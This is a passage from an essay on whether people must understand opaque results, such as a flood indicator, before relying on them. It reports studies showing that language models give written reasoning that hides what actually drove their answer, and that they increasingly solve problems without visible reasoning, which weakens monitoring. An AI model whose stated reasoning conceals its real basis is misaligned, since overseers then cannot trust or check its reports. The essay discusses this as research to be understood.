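of days. The rule "q never raises the alarm" therefore agrees with q about 94 per cent of the time and explains nothing. A rule based on heavy rain might agree even more often, and a hydrologist would find it persuasive. But suppose q really responds to the level of a lake that fills when it rains. If someone drains the lake, q will stop working, and the hydrologist who believed the rule about rain will not expect it.

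Afroogh and colleagues conclude that experts should focus on verifying a system's outputs rather than on explanations added afterwards. This is good advice where results come in quickly, as with weather forecasts, but nobody can verify outputs for conditions that have not occurred. They also recommend studying models from the inside, which might reveal the dependence on the lake.

Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations may be unfaithful too. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported that answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

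Written reasoning can also leave out much of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. An institution that reads an agent's records to learn how it reached a result may therefore see only part of the reasoning.

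People can also overestimate what they have understood. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described three illusions that AI tools may encourage. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, or that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also regard a tool as objective, although it reflects the choices and data of the people who made it. Messeri and Crockett drew on research into human thinking and did not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. Labeling a result "understood" would not remove the risk they describe, because people under an illusion would apply the label sincerely.

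A better test is to ask anyone who claims to know what q measures to predict, before the agency releases water from a reservoir, whether q will rise and by roughly how much. A plausible explanation made up to fit past values of q will often fail this test.

### When to insist on understanding

A strict rule that people must understand a result before relying on it would have delayed useful results for a long time. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works.

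Whether an explanation is worth waiting for depends on what people stand to lose. Suppose that sending out crews on q's alarms would prevent £2 million of damage a year, that explaining q would take three years, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that the explanation would reveal. (All these figures are invented.) If the fault would cost £5 million, waiting avoids an expected loss of £0.5 million but gives up an expected benefit of

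0.9 × 3 × £2 million = £5.4 million.

The agency should start using q now. But if staff relied on q alone, the fault could cost £100 million. Waiting would then avoid an expected loss of £10 million and be the better choice. Keeping the ordinary forecast running may be cheaper than either.

To use a result as a hypothesis, people need only know what the claim is. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas lost nothing by trying concepts that nobody could define. To use a result as a tool, people also need to know the conditions under which it has been tested and have a fallback for when it fails. They can have both without an explanation of why the tool works, as weather forecasters do.

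Mathematics and empirical science differ in what people need before using a result as a premise. Mathematicians can build on a formally verified theorem that nobody understands, provided they have checked its statement and they disclose that their work depends on it. An engineer who builds q into a bridge standard will be applying it to rivers where nobody has tested it, and so needs either new tests on those rivers or an explanation good enough to predict where q will fail.

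Public action requires reasons that the people affected can contest, but those reasons don't always have to include a mechanism. Patients, for example, can use trial results and known side effects to decide whether to take lithium. The demand for an explanation is strongest when an action is hard to reverse, conditions may move outside the tested range, and no independent check would give a warning in time. All three conditions would hold if an agency evacuated a town based on q alone just after someone had built a dam on the town's river.
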